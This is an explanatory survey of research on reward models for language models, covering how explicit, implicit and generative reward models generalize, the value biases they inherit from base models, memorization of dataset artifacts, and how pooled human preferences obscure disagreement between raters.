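Pretraining can give a model economic structure. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a neural network pretrained on artificial data from an economic model of option prices, then trained further on real prices. This network substantially outperformed both the economic model and networks trained only on real data. But general pretraining doesn't guarantee consistent behavior. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) examines language models' own choices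 in seven standard economic decision problems. A description of a model's behavior in one version of a problem often transferred poorly to another version with the same underlying structure.

Most reward models have some structure because they assume the Bradley-Terry formula, but that formula only specifies how scores lead to choices. It leaves the network free to score a response in almost any way. In the lottery experiment, prospect theory could extrapolate to new lotteries because it specifies how prizes and probabilities combine to produce a value. An equivalent for chat replies would have to specify how qualities such as accuracy, tone and length combine, and economists' models of lotteries don't show how to do that.

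The problem with narrow data in the lottery experiment applies to reward models too. The experiment suggests that more structure might reduce errors caused by unfamiliar examples, but not errors caused by different judgments of the same example. Le and colleagues' helpfulness datasets differ both in their examples and in how examples are judged.

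## How much do the architecture and the starting language model matter?

Even with the same comparisons and loss, how well a reward model transfers depends on how its network produces scores and which language model it starts from. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of reward model with the same comparisons, loss and language models. On reworded answers, one kind ranked 69% of pairs correctly and the other 58%. Other researchers have found that reward models built on different language models assign different values to words such as "freedom" and "love", even after identical preference training.

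### Three ways to get a score

Most of the reward models described so far are explicit, with an added output layer that computes the score. If $h(x,y)$ is the language model's internal representation of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, and $u$ is the layer's weights, the score is

$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y).$$

An implicit reward model has no added layer. It comes from direct preference optimization (DPO). Since the best policy under the usual penalty multiplies each starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, a policy $\pi$ implies the reward

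$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Any policy trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model. Its score for a response measures how much training has raised the probability of that response. The score also includes a constant for each prompt, which cancels when comparing responses to the same prompt. Ignoring this constant, with $\beta = 0.1$, a response that has become ten times more likely scores 0.23, and one that has become ten times less likely scores −0.23. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that people will prefer the first response 61% of the time.

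A generative reward model gives its judgment in words, with or without a written assessment. In the simplest version, the language model reads a response followed by a question such as "Is the answer correct?", and the probability it gives to "Yes" is the score. Other versions read two responses and pick one.

### Implicit models on unfamiliar data

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models on three preference datasets, starting from three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. The two kinds were about equally accurate on held-out data from the training dataset, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments. Across five settings where the test data differed from the training data, the implicit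 models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

The implicit model's weakness also affected policies trained on its labels. Lin and colleagues used each kind of model to label new responses for two further rounds of DPO. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels, but only to 11.1% with the implicit model's.

Razin and colleagues wanted to know why two such similar models behave differently. They trained six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 2,000 UltraFeedback comparisons. For some tests, GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the responses, which changed the words but not the meaning. The table shows average pairwise accuracy in percent. The generative models in this experiment answered "Yes" or "No" without writing an assessment.

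| Test data | Explicit | Implicit | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 71.4 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 66.7 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 66.0 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 67.2 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4 | 59.3 | 56.5 |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4 | 83.0 | 78.6 |

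The implicit models did worst on every version of UltraFeedback, but they matched or beat the explicit ones on mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues' main tests covered chat, instructions and summaries, which may be why explicit models did better on nearly all of them.

A second experiment trained both kinds of model on 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH, a dataset of solutions to mathematics problems. Both scored 97% on held-out RewardMATH pairs, but on RewardBench's mathematics pairs the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. The implicit models had done much better on those RewardBench pairs when trained on general chat instead of mathematics.

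### Why wording affects implicit models more

The explanation that Razin and colleagues propose comes from working out how one training step changes the score of a response outside the training data. They assume that the language model's internal representations stay fixed and only the final layer learns. For an explicit model, a step on a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ changes the score of a new response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ by

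$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\; h(\bar x,\bar y)\cdot\big(h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong choice. The new response gains if its representation is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Because these representations largely encode meaning, training on "yes" can raise the score of "certainly".

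The final layer of an implicit model has a separate set of weights for each token in the vocabulary. If all responses are one token long, training the model to prefer "yes" to "no" changes only the weights for those two tokens. The weights for "certainly" and "nope" don't change, so the gap between their scores stays at its initial value of zero. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model in this setting never ranks more than 50% of pairs of unseen tokens correctly, however long it trains. An explicit model can rank the same pairs correctly if its representations of good and bad responses differ in the same way as they did in training.

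With longer responses, an implicit model can do worse than guessing. Researchers trained models to prefer replies that agreed with a statement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", over replies that disagreed, such as "Considering the statement, I say no". They then tested the models on new wordings, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". Explicit models ranked every new pair correctly, while implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly.

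The implicit models had learned the preference almost backwards for the new wordings. Training makes "yes" more likely after "A truthful reply is" and after similar openings such as "My response would be". That leaves less probability for "certainly", so its score falls. Training also makes "no" less likely, which leaves more probability for "nope" and raises its score.

The proof covers only fixed representations and one-token responses. But the weakness also appeared in experiments that trained the whole network, including the UltraFeedback tests, which used responses of ordinary length.

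#### Other explanations

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to produce them. This counters some researchers' suggestion that implicit models struggle because they must learn to do both, and producing is often harder. An implicit model can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct answers rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, so a language model that started with a one-in-a-trillion chance of answering correctly would still have at most a 1-in-45-million chance.

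They confirmed this with a task in which finding an answer is much harder than checking one. Given a network of ten points, the models had to recognize routes that visit every point once and return to the start. Implicit models identified the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, and explicit models in 98.0%. When asked to produce routes, the implicit models found no valid ones.

Two other differences might have mattered. An implicit score depends on the representations at every token of a response, while an explicit score uses only the one at the last token. An implicit score also subtracts the starting model's log probability. The pattern stayed the same when an explicit model averaged the representations of all the tokens, and when an implicit model left out the starting model's log probability.

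These tests strengthen the explanation based on wording, but that explanation doesn't account for the implicit models' better results on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that other factors are probably involved.

### Generative models on unfamiliar tasks

In the UltraFeedback experiment, the generative models transferred about as well as the explicit ones. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) found a clearer advantage for a generative model that reads both responses and answers "A" or "B". They trained this model and an explicit one on the same 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference datasets. The table gives pairwise accuracy for models based on Llama 8B.

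| Test data | Explicit | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback (source) | 69.3% | 66.8% |
| RewardBench | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty) | 76.0% | 80.3% |

The generative model was less accurate on the source and more accurate on both targets, so a developer who tested only on the source would have picked the model that transferred worse. Models based on Llama 3B showed the same pattern, though on HHH-Alignment the generative one led by only 1.1 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that explicit models overfit more easily because their task is simpler. The harder task of reading two responses and an instruction may lead a model to learn something more general. Seeing the responses side by side may also help, since Razin and colleagues' generative models judged them one at a time and had no such advantage in transfer. But the two experiments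 also used very different amounts of data.

#### Written assessments

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested generative models that write an assessment first. The models were trained on labels recording whether a solution was correct, not on human preferences. The training questions covered 14 subjects, and the models were tested on choosing the best of 16 solutions to questions from other tests. On graduate-level science, a generative model that judged whole solutions did better than the explicit models. Generative models also did significantly better in medicine and law.

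On the original 14 subjects, the generative model that wrote a judgment of each step did worse than the explicit models. Such a model has more chances to reject a correct step when a solution is longer, and it also tends to mark solutions wrong even if they recover from an early mistake.

Lee and colleagues also trained models on one subject at a time instead of all 14. This made the explicit models perform much worse but had little effect on the generative ones, so generative models seem to need less data. However, the generative models also learned from assessments written by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, while the explicit models had only the labels. The generative models were also much slower, taking about 0.057 seconds per solution compared with 0.0005, because the researchers averaged ten written assessments.

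#### Where the advantage shrinks

A large language model that hasn't been trained as a judge doesn't necessarily do better than a small explicit model. *RMGAP* (2026) tests how well reward models handle diverse preferences. An explicit model with 8 billion parameters ranked 69.97% of pairs correctly, and Qwen3-235B, which was only prompted to rank the responses, got 69.77%. The two were also nearly equal at picking the best of several responses, but the explicit model scored 58% on ranking consistency, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B.

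A model that chooses between "A" and "B" is also harder to use in reinforcement learning, which needs a score for each response rather than a comparison. Wang and colleagues get a score by comparing each response with a reference response in both orders and averaging the probabilities that it wins. *RRC* (2026) reports that this kind of conversion loses much of the generative model's advantage. It compared an explicit and a generative model that both started from Llama 3B and were trained on the same comparisons. The generative model was significantly better at ranking responses, but only marginally better as a source of scores for reinforcement learning.

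### Values inherited from the starting model

The starting language model can also influence a reward model's scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. Half of their 54 prompts asked about the best thing, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half asked about the worst.

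Each reward model scored the same nouns as possible answers to each prompt. The nouns came from a dictionary psychologists compiled for two broad kinds of value. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. The researchers ranked the nouns by score and recorded the median rank of each kind.

For prompts about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. For prompts about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were moderate, between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks were normally distributed, a random result from the group with the higher average rank would be higher than a random result from the other group about 61% of the time.

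Llama-based models favored agency only relative to Gemma-based models. When the researchers ranked every token that the two families share, the ten best answers from Llama-based models included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models.

Different preference data can't fully explain the contrast. Some of the same researchers had earlier examined two reward models that one developer trained on the same comparisons. The Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based one favored variations of "Freedom".

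#### Tracing the difference

Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma themselves gave to the words, both before and after the developers had trained them to follow instructions. The researchers then treated the difference between the two language models as an implicit reward. If $p$ is the probability that Gemma gives to a word and $q$ is the probability that Llama gives to it, the word's score is

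$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\ln q - \ln p).$$

The first factor prevents words that neither model would use from dominating the results. On the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model. The gap generally grew with model size.

#### How much preference data it takes

To see whether preference training removes the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3B and Gemma 2B with the same data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed until about a third of the way through training, and then stayed roughly constant.

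They also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback. More data reduced the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate it. Even with the most data, a gap persisted between the Llama-based model and one based on Qwen, which favored communion more strongly than Gemma did.

Two existing reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values. In their own experiments, Christian and colleagues trained only small matrices added to the network, so training all the weights might have removed more of the difference.

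This difference is between whole families of language models, unlike the disagreement between random seeds, so the members of an ensemble built on a single family would probably share that family's bias.

#### What one-word answers can show

Researchers can score every possible one-word answer, so the test doesn't depend on a sample. But people rarely ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever in one word, and few preference datasets are likely to contain such comparisons. The test may therefore show a reward model's default preferences when its training data give little guidance. That is relevant to transfer, but the test doesn't measure how often the same bias would change a choice between two ordinary responses.

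Christian and colleagues cite some evidence from longer answers. The earlier study used a search algorithm to construct high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns, but those answers were still artificial. The researchers also didn't train policies on the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, so it isn't known how much of the difference would appear in the answers users see.

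## What do reward models pick up from their training data besides preference?

A reward model can learn which chatbot's style people in its training data usually favored, or that longer answers usually won. Such cues raise accuracy on new data from the same source but may mislead the model on other data. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for these cues by working out which comparisons reward models can predict by generalizing and which they have to memorize.

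### Measuring memorization

The researchers used two datasets in which people chatted with language models and judged the replies. PRISM supplied 57,900 comparisons, and the opening replies in its conversations came from 21 models. The English part of Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, supplied another 137,000 comparisons, and all of its replies came from one Llama model.

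For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same 1B Llama reward model 25 times, leaving out a different group of users each time. Every comparison was in the training data for 20 models and absent for the other five. A comparison's memorization score is the average probability that the 20 models give to the response the person chose, minus the average for the other five.

If these averages are 0.95 and 0.40, the score is 0.55, and the models predict the choice well only after seeing it. If they are 0.95 and 0.93, the score is 0.02, because the models can predict the choice from patterns in the other data. A pair the models get wrong either way, with averages of 0.30 and 0.28, also scores 0.02, so the researchers analyzed the two averages separately as well.

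Most comparisons had high averages in both cases, and few had high memorization scores. To find out what set those few apart, the researchers labeled each response with 84 features, such as length, politeness and whether it refused the request. They added the datasets' records about users and chat models, then trained a small network to predict the three quantities. The table gives the share of variation the network explained.

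| Quantity predicted | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability, comparison seen in training | 56% | 63% |
| Average probability, comparison not seen | 52% | 38% |
| Memorization score | 39% | 33% |

These are associations, so they don't prove that a feature caused a reward model's prediction.

### What the models memorized

The models memorized many comparisons that people had found easy. PRISM users rated each reply from 1 to 100. On comparisons the models had trained on, they predicted the choice more confidently the further apart the two ratings were. On unseen comparisons, the difference in ratings hardly mattered except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a poor use of memory, which would help more on close or controversial comparisons that general rules get wrong.

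For PRISM, part of this pattern may come from the training method, because the loss already accounted for the difference in ratings. The pattern also appeared for Community Alignment, where the loss didn't do this. But Community Alignment's users gave no ratings, so the researchers had to estimate the strength of preferences from prompts that several users had answered.

#### Signs of where the data came from

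In PRISM, the strongest influence on memorization was which chat model had written each reply. The reward models favored some chat models over others, much as people did. When a usually favored chat model lost a comparison, the reward models' predictions were moderately worse if they had trained on that comparison and much worse if they hadn't. Favoring the better chat models makes sense within PRISM, but the style of these 21 models may be only weakly related to the quality of a newer model's answers.

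On the Community Alignment dataset, the reward models did much worse on unseen comparisons from people with no more than a secondary education. Nearly all of these people joined in a second wave of recruitment meant to include more people with less education. Their English and topics were similar to everyone else's. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models were memorizing a user trait that reflected how the dataset was built. However, education and recruitment wave almost coincide in this dataset, so the less educated users may instead have had different preferences.

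#### Length and compliance

The reward models also learned that longer, more complex answers are usually preferred, and that complying with a request is usually preferred to refusing. They relied on these rules more for unseen comparisons than for ones they had trained on, because they had memorized the exceptions. In PRISM, the most heavily memorized comparisons were typically those where the person chose a very brief answer, sometimes a single word. Memorized exceptions help little on a new dataset, so the model goes back to favoring longer answers and compliance.

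#### Limits of the experiment

Most reward models in use have far more than 1B parameters. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 3B model and fewer training runs, and reached the same conclusions. The larger model memorized slightly more and did only slightly better on unseen comparisons. Verhoeven and colleagues don't extend these conclusions to models with more than 10B parameters.

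The researchers also trained for longer than a developer normally would. Accuracy on held-out data was highest after one pass through the comparisons, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for Community Alignment, and fell to 63% and 69% after the three passes used in the experiment. Stopping after one pass would probably have reduced memorization. But they trained only about 2% as many parameters as the model contains, which usually leads to less memorization than training all of them.

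### Datasets that disagree

A reward model also learns preferences that hold in one dataset but not in another. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared three datasets: PRISM, which focuses on controversial topics; MultiPref, which has judgments from experts and non-experts; and Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers. They used a language model to mark which response in each pair showed more of a trait, such as politeness, and compared these marks with people's choices.

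Their measure of a trait's effect, called strength, is

$$\text{strength} = (2a - 1)\times s,$$

where $s$ is the share of pairs in which one response shows more of the trait and $a$ is how often people prefer that response. Politeness had a strength of 0.14 in MultiPref, 0.15 in PRISM and 0.01 in Chatbot Arena. The table gives approximate values of $a$, with $s$ in parentheses.

| Response that | MultiPref | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
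|---|---|---|---|
| is more polite | 71% (34%) | 63% (58%) | 51% (42%) |
| uses more casual language | 60% (7%) | 35% (17%) | 60% (12%) |
| refuses to answer | 59% (5%) | 34% (16%) | 13% (7%) |
| is more offensive | 15% (1%) | 29% (2%) | 87% (1%) |

The politeness figures depend on a trait that is hard to judge. When two of the researchers labeled 101 pairs, they agreed little better than chance on whether the responses in a pair differed in politeness. Polite responses may also win for other reasons, such as being longer.

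In MultiPref, different judges compared the same pairs of answers. The strength of their preference for longer answers was 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. It varied more across the three datasets, from 0.16 to 0.34. The prompts, the answers and the instructions to annotators may therefore affect this preference more than the judges' expertise does.

#### Refusals, jokes and sustainability

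Findeis and colleagues started from a list of 40 traits. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead found traits automatically, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down the difference between two responses into a few recurring components. A language model then described each component in words. Across seven datasets, these components captured on average 67% of a fitted reward model's advantage over guessing.

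In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, after adjusting for length. The answers that beat refusals were often unsafe. But in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, complying with a violent or illegal request when the other response refused lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. Reddit users liked jokes and informal language, while annotators for HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked them.

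Some of these preferences should not carry over to new prompts. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left. Movva and colleagues attribute this to sustainability being irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model that learned to penalize the subject itself would misjudge answers to a question about recycling.

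Verhoeven and colleagues had difficulty reproducing the published features with the same technique, so any single feature may be unreliable. The finding about refusals is more secure because Findeis and colleagues reached it by a different method.

#### Agreeing with the user

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured whether people prefer responses that agree with them. For each kind of claim a user might make, they took the share of response pairs in which people preferred the response that agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which people preferred the one that agreed less.

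| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Agreement with valid claims is usually appropriate, and raters in all three datasets favored it. But if most claims in a dataset are valid, a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that raters made different judgments in each dataset. Chatbot Arena's voters compared answers to their own questions, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers judged helpfulness as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment's annotators were sampled across five countries to study diverse values.

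#### Mixing datasets

Developers often combine several preference datasets, which can cancel out preferences or extend them to prompts where they don't hold. In an equal mix of the refusal pairs from MultiPref and Chatbot Arena, the refusal would be the preferred response about 36% of the time. A reward model that couldn't distinguish the two sources would learn to score refusals lower, although MultiPref's annotators favored them. If it could distinguish them, perhaps by the style of the prompts, it might fit both sources well, but how it scored refusals on a new prompt could then depend on which dataset the prompt resembled.

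### How the choice of pairs shapes the scores

People can express a preference only about qualities that differ between the responses in a pair, so their choices could not separate accuracy from length when the two always occurred together. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's paired responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question, while Community Alignment's differed in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. This is probably because PRISM drew its responses independently from many models, while Community Alignment prompted one model to write four answers with diverse values.

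#### Pairing the best of several responses

Developers often build a comparison by generating $N$ responses, having a judge pick the best, and pairing it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a Bradley-Terry model learns from such pairs. They began with a simpler case in which the rejected response is a new, independent sample from the same language model.

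Let $F$ be the share of the language model's responses that are worse than a given response. If there are very many possible responses, the given one appears as the chosen response about $NF^{N-1}$ times as often as it appears in ordinary output. The best-fitting score is the logarithm of this ratio, which is

$$r = (N-1)\ln F + \text{constant}.$$

This score always ranks responses correctly, but it depends only on their rank and on $N$, so it doesn't measure how much better one response is than another. Suppose one response is better than 90% of the language model's output and another is better than 45%. The reward model will put the odds in favor of the first at 2 to 1 if $N$ is 2, 8 to 1 if $N$ is 4, and 128 to 1 if $N$ is 8, even though the responses and the judge are the same each time.

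In practice the rejected response usually comes from the same set of $N$. A judge who never errs then always prefers the better response in a pair, so no finite scores fit best, as with any unanimous preference. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the size of the scores is limited, the gaps between the fitted scores approach those of the simpler version as $N$ grows.

#### Choosing how many responses to generate

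A larger $N$ produces wider gaps, which make each comparison more informative, but it also concentrates the comparisons on the best responses. Both responses in a pair come from the worse half of the output only if all $N$ do, which happens with probability $1/2^N$. Among 1,000 comparisons, both responses would fall in that half in about 250 if $N$ is 2, about 63 if $N$ is 4, and about 4 if $N$ is 8. With $N = 8$, the reward model's training data would therefore contain very little evidence about which of two poor answers is worse.

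Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large $N$ when judgments are scarce and a small one when generating responses is the main constraint. Another option is to rank all $N$ responses and use every pair, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. About 250 in every 1,000 comparisons would then be between two responses from the worse half, whatever the value of $N$, but people would have to judge more carefully than if they only picked a winner.

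#### Answers near the boundary

The formula also implies that the reward gap between two responses grows with the share of generated responses that fall between them. Pukdee and colleagues suggest generating more responses that fall between those the reward model most needs to distinguish. For a safety model, these may be harmful answers and merely acceptable ones.

Suppose $N$ is 4 and 20% of the output is worse than a particular harmful answer. If 25% is worse than the acceptable answer, the fitted odds favor the acceptable one by $(0.25/0.20)^3$, or about 2 to 1. If the developer generates more mediocre and borderline answers, so that 60% of the output is worse than the acceptable answer and 20% is still worse than the harmful one, the odds rise to 27 to 1. A dataset made up mostly of excellent and terrible answers would only weakly separate the acceptable answer from the harmful one.

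The theory assumes a judge who always identifies the best response. People make mistakes, probably most often when judging borderline answers, so adding such answers could help less in practice.

A developer can also choose which existing responses people judge. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) calculate how often to ask people about each of many lists of items in order to learn the most from a limited number of judgments.

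### More comparisons or more variety?

Aouad and colleagues found that reward models improve very slowly with more comparisons, but they tested theirs on new prompts of the same kind. For new tasks, the number of different tasks in the training data may matter more than the number of comparisons.

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often people prefer the longer of two answers, and this varies from task to task, so that the results of two comparisons from the same task have a correlation of 0.1. With $m$ comparisons from each of $k$ randomly chosen tasks, the estimate is as precise as one based on

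$$\frac{km}{1+0.1(m-1)}$$

comparisons that each come from a different task.

| Tasks | Comparisons per task | Total comparisons | Equivalent number from separate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 100 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 198 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 5,263 |

Doubling the comparisons per task achieves almost nothing here, while doubling the number of tasks doubles the useful information.

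Some of the transfer experiments also suggest that variety in the training data helps. Zeng and colleagues' process reward models did better when trained on a mixture of subjects than on the same number of mathematics examples, and the errors of Andrews and colleagues' random forests varied less when the forests were fitted to three groups of people instead of one. But neither experiment tested a preference-trained reward model on a new task while varying the number of comparisons and the number of tasks separately, so they don't show how much more variety would help such a model.

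Benchmarks can also overstate the benefit of more training data. Verhoeven and colleagues cite a finding from RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, that reward models scored markedly lower when the test left out prompts similar to those in common training sets. If a larger training set contains more prompts like the test's, accuracy on that test may rise without any improvement on unfamiliar tasks.

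A small number of comparisons can have a large effect if they all concern the same kind of choice. Movva and colleagues trained a 3B reward model on Chatbot Arena's votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where it chose the right answer 8.9% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons in which a refusal contrasted most clearly with a more compliant answer. Accuracy on safety rose to 46.2%, with no significant change on the rest of the benchmark. The reversed labels reflect the researchers' view of which answers are safe, so the model became safer by departing from the preferences of Chatbot Arena's users.

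## Does a reward learned from one group of people hold for another?

Chatbot Arena's voters and HH-RLHF's annotators disagreed about refusals, but a standard reward model gives each response the same score regardless of who will read it. When the people in the training data disagree, the score is a compromise that depends on how many people of each kind the developer recruited.

### Pooled preferences

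Suppose answer A is brief and answer B is detailed, and 60% of raters prefer A while 40% prefer B. The Bradley-Terry model fits this split by scoring A higher than B by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If it were fitted to a population with the opposite split, it would score B higher by the same amount. A reward model fitted to the first population would rank this pair correctly for 60% of the people in that population but only 40% of those in the second.

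When a modest majority of people prefer one answer, reinforcement learning can produce a policy that gives that answer almost every time. In the table, the policy starts out equally likely to give either answer, and the penalty for moving away from its starting point has a weight of 0.1.

| Raters who prefer A | Score of A minus score of B | Trained policy's chance of giving A |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
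| 51% | 0.04 | 60% |
| 40% | −0.41 | 2% |

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that a policy that ignores who is asking can't serve users well when they split 51–49 between two answers. Always giving the majority's answer disappoints 49% of users every time, while giving each answer in proportion to its popularity disappoints everyone about half the time.

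Tailoring a policy to each user helps only if people's tastes are stable. If 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, a policy tailored to each user can satisfy everyone, while one that gives everyone the same answer can satisfy at most 60%. But if every person is undecided and picks A 60% of the time, tailoring doesn't help. A dataset of comparisons without the raters' identities would look the same in both cases.

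### What anonymous comparisons leave out

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this. When each comparison comes from an anonymous person who has to choose, the data determine the average preference on each question, but not whether the disagreement is lasting or how many people had no preference and picked only because they had to. Here are three populations that would all choose A 60% of the time.

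| Population | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | Would choose "no preference" if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always pick A, 80% don't care and pick at random | 48% | 40% | 80% |

Asking the same person twice reveals the lasting disagreement. Score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and let $\tau$ be the variance between people in their average answer. Then

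$$P(\text{two people disagree}) - P(\text{one person disagrees with themselves}) = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

In the table, $\tau$ is 0, 0.96 and 0.16. Repeated questions don't show how many people are indifferent, so a developer who wants to know that also has to offer a "no preference" option. The developer has a reason to personalize if disagreement lasts, and to average more answers if they are random.

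Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data and assumed that a person's two answers are independent given that person's taste. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make disagreement look more lasting than it is.

Rater identities also help without repeated questions, because they link one person's answers to different questions. A ranking of several responses similarly links one person's comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons can't identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. For example, if half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50, as it would if everyone were guessing. But the full rankings would contain only two of the six possible orders, whereas guessing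 would produce all six.

#### Lukewarm coffee

A model that treats two people as one can learn to produce a result that neither wants. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated two raters comparing coffees at different temperatures, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot. They pooled the comparisons without recording who made them, and a model trained on them under the assumption of a single rater learned to serve lukewarm coffee.

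If one rater likes iced coffee and the other likes hot, any change in temperature between those two pleases one rater and displeases the other. Their pooled choices are therefore close to 50–50 and give little reason to score lukewarm coffee below iced or hot. Both raters also prefer lukewarm coffee to the most extreme temperatures. A single rater who liked both iced and hot coffee would produce quite different comparisons, because that person would choose either one over lukewarm.

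Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect in a small language model. They simulated one rater who liked sentences of up to 20 tokens and another who liked sentences of 30 to 50. After training on their pooled preferences, the model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than a model of either rater's taste would. When a single simulated rater liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both. The researchers separated the two coffee drinkers without rater identities, but the same approach failed on the sentences.

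### Whose opinions existing models match

Most published reward models learned from pooled comparisons, so it's natural to ask whose views they ended up with. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with the answers of people in 60 demographic groups to 493 questions from surveys of Americans by the Pew Research Center. Each reward model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For questions whose answers have a natural order, the measure of agreement is

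$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1},$$

averaged over questions, where $N$ is the number of possible answers and $W$ is the average number of steps by which one set of answers would have to move to match the other. Suppose a reward model gives 50% to "agree", 30% to "unsure" and 20% to "disagree", while a group's answers are 20%, 30% and 50%. Moving 30% of the answers by two steps would make them match, so $W$ is 0.6 and the alignment is 0.7.

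How well a reward model matched a group's opinions depended mainly on the model. Elle also used PRISM, with a different measure of distance, and found that alignment with its participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But when groups were ranked by how well each model matched them, the order tended to be similar. On the Pew questions, the correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.67. It was 0.91 among income groups and 0.83 among political parties, but only 0.30 among ethnic groups. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less well.

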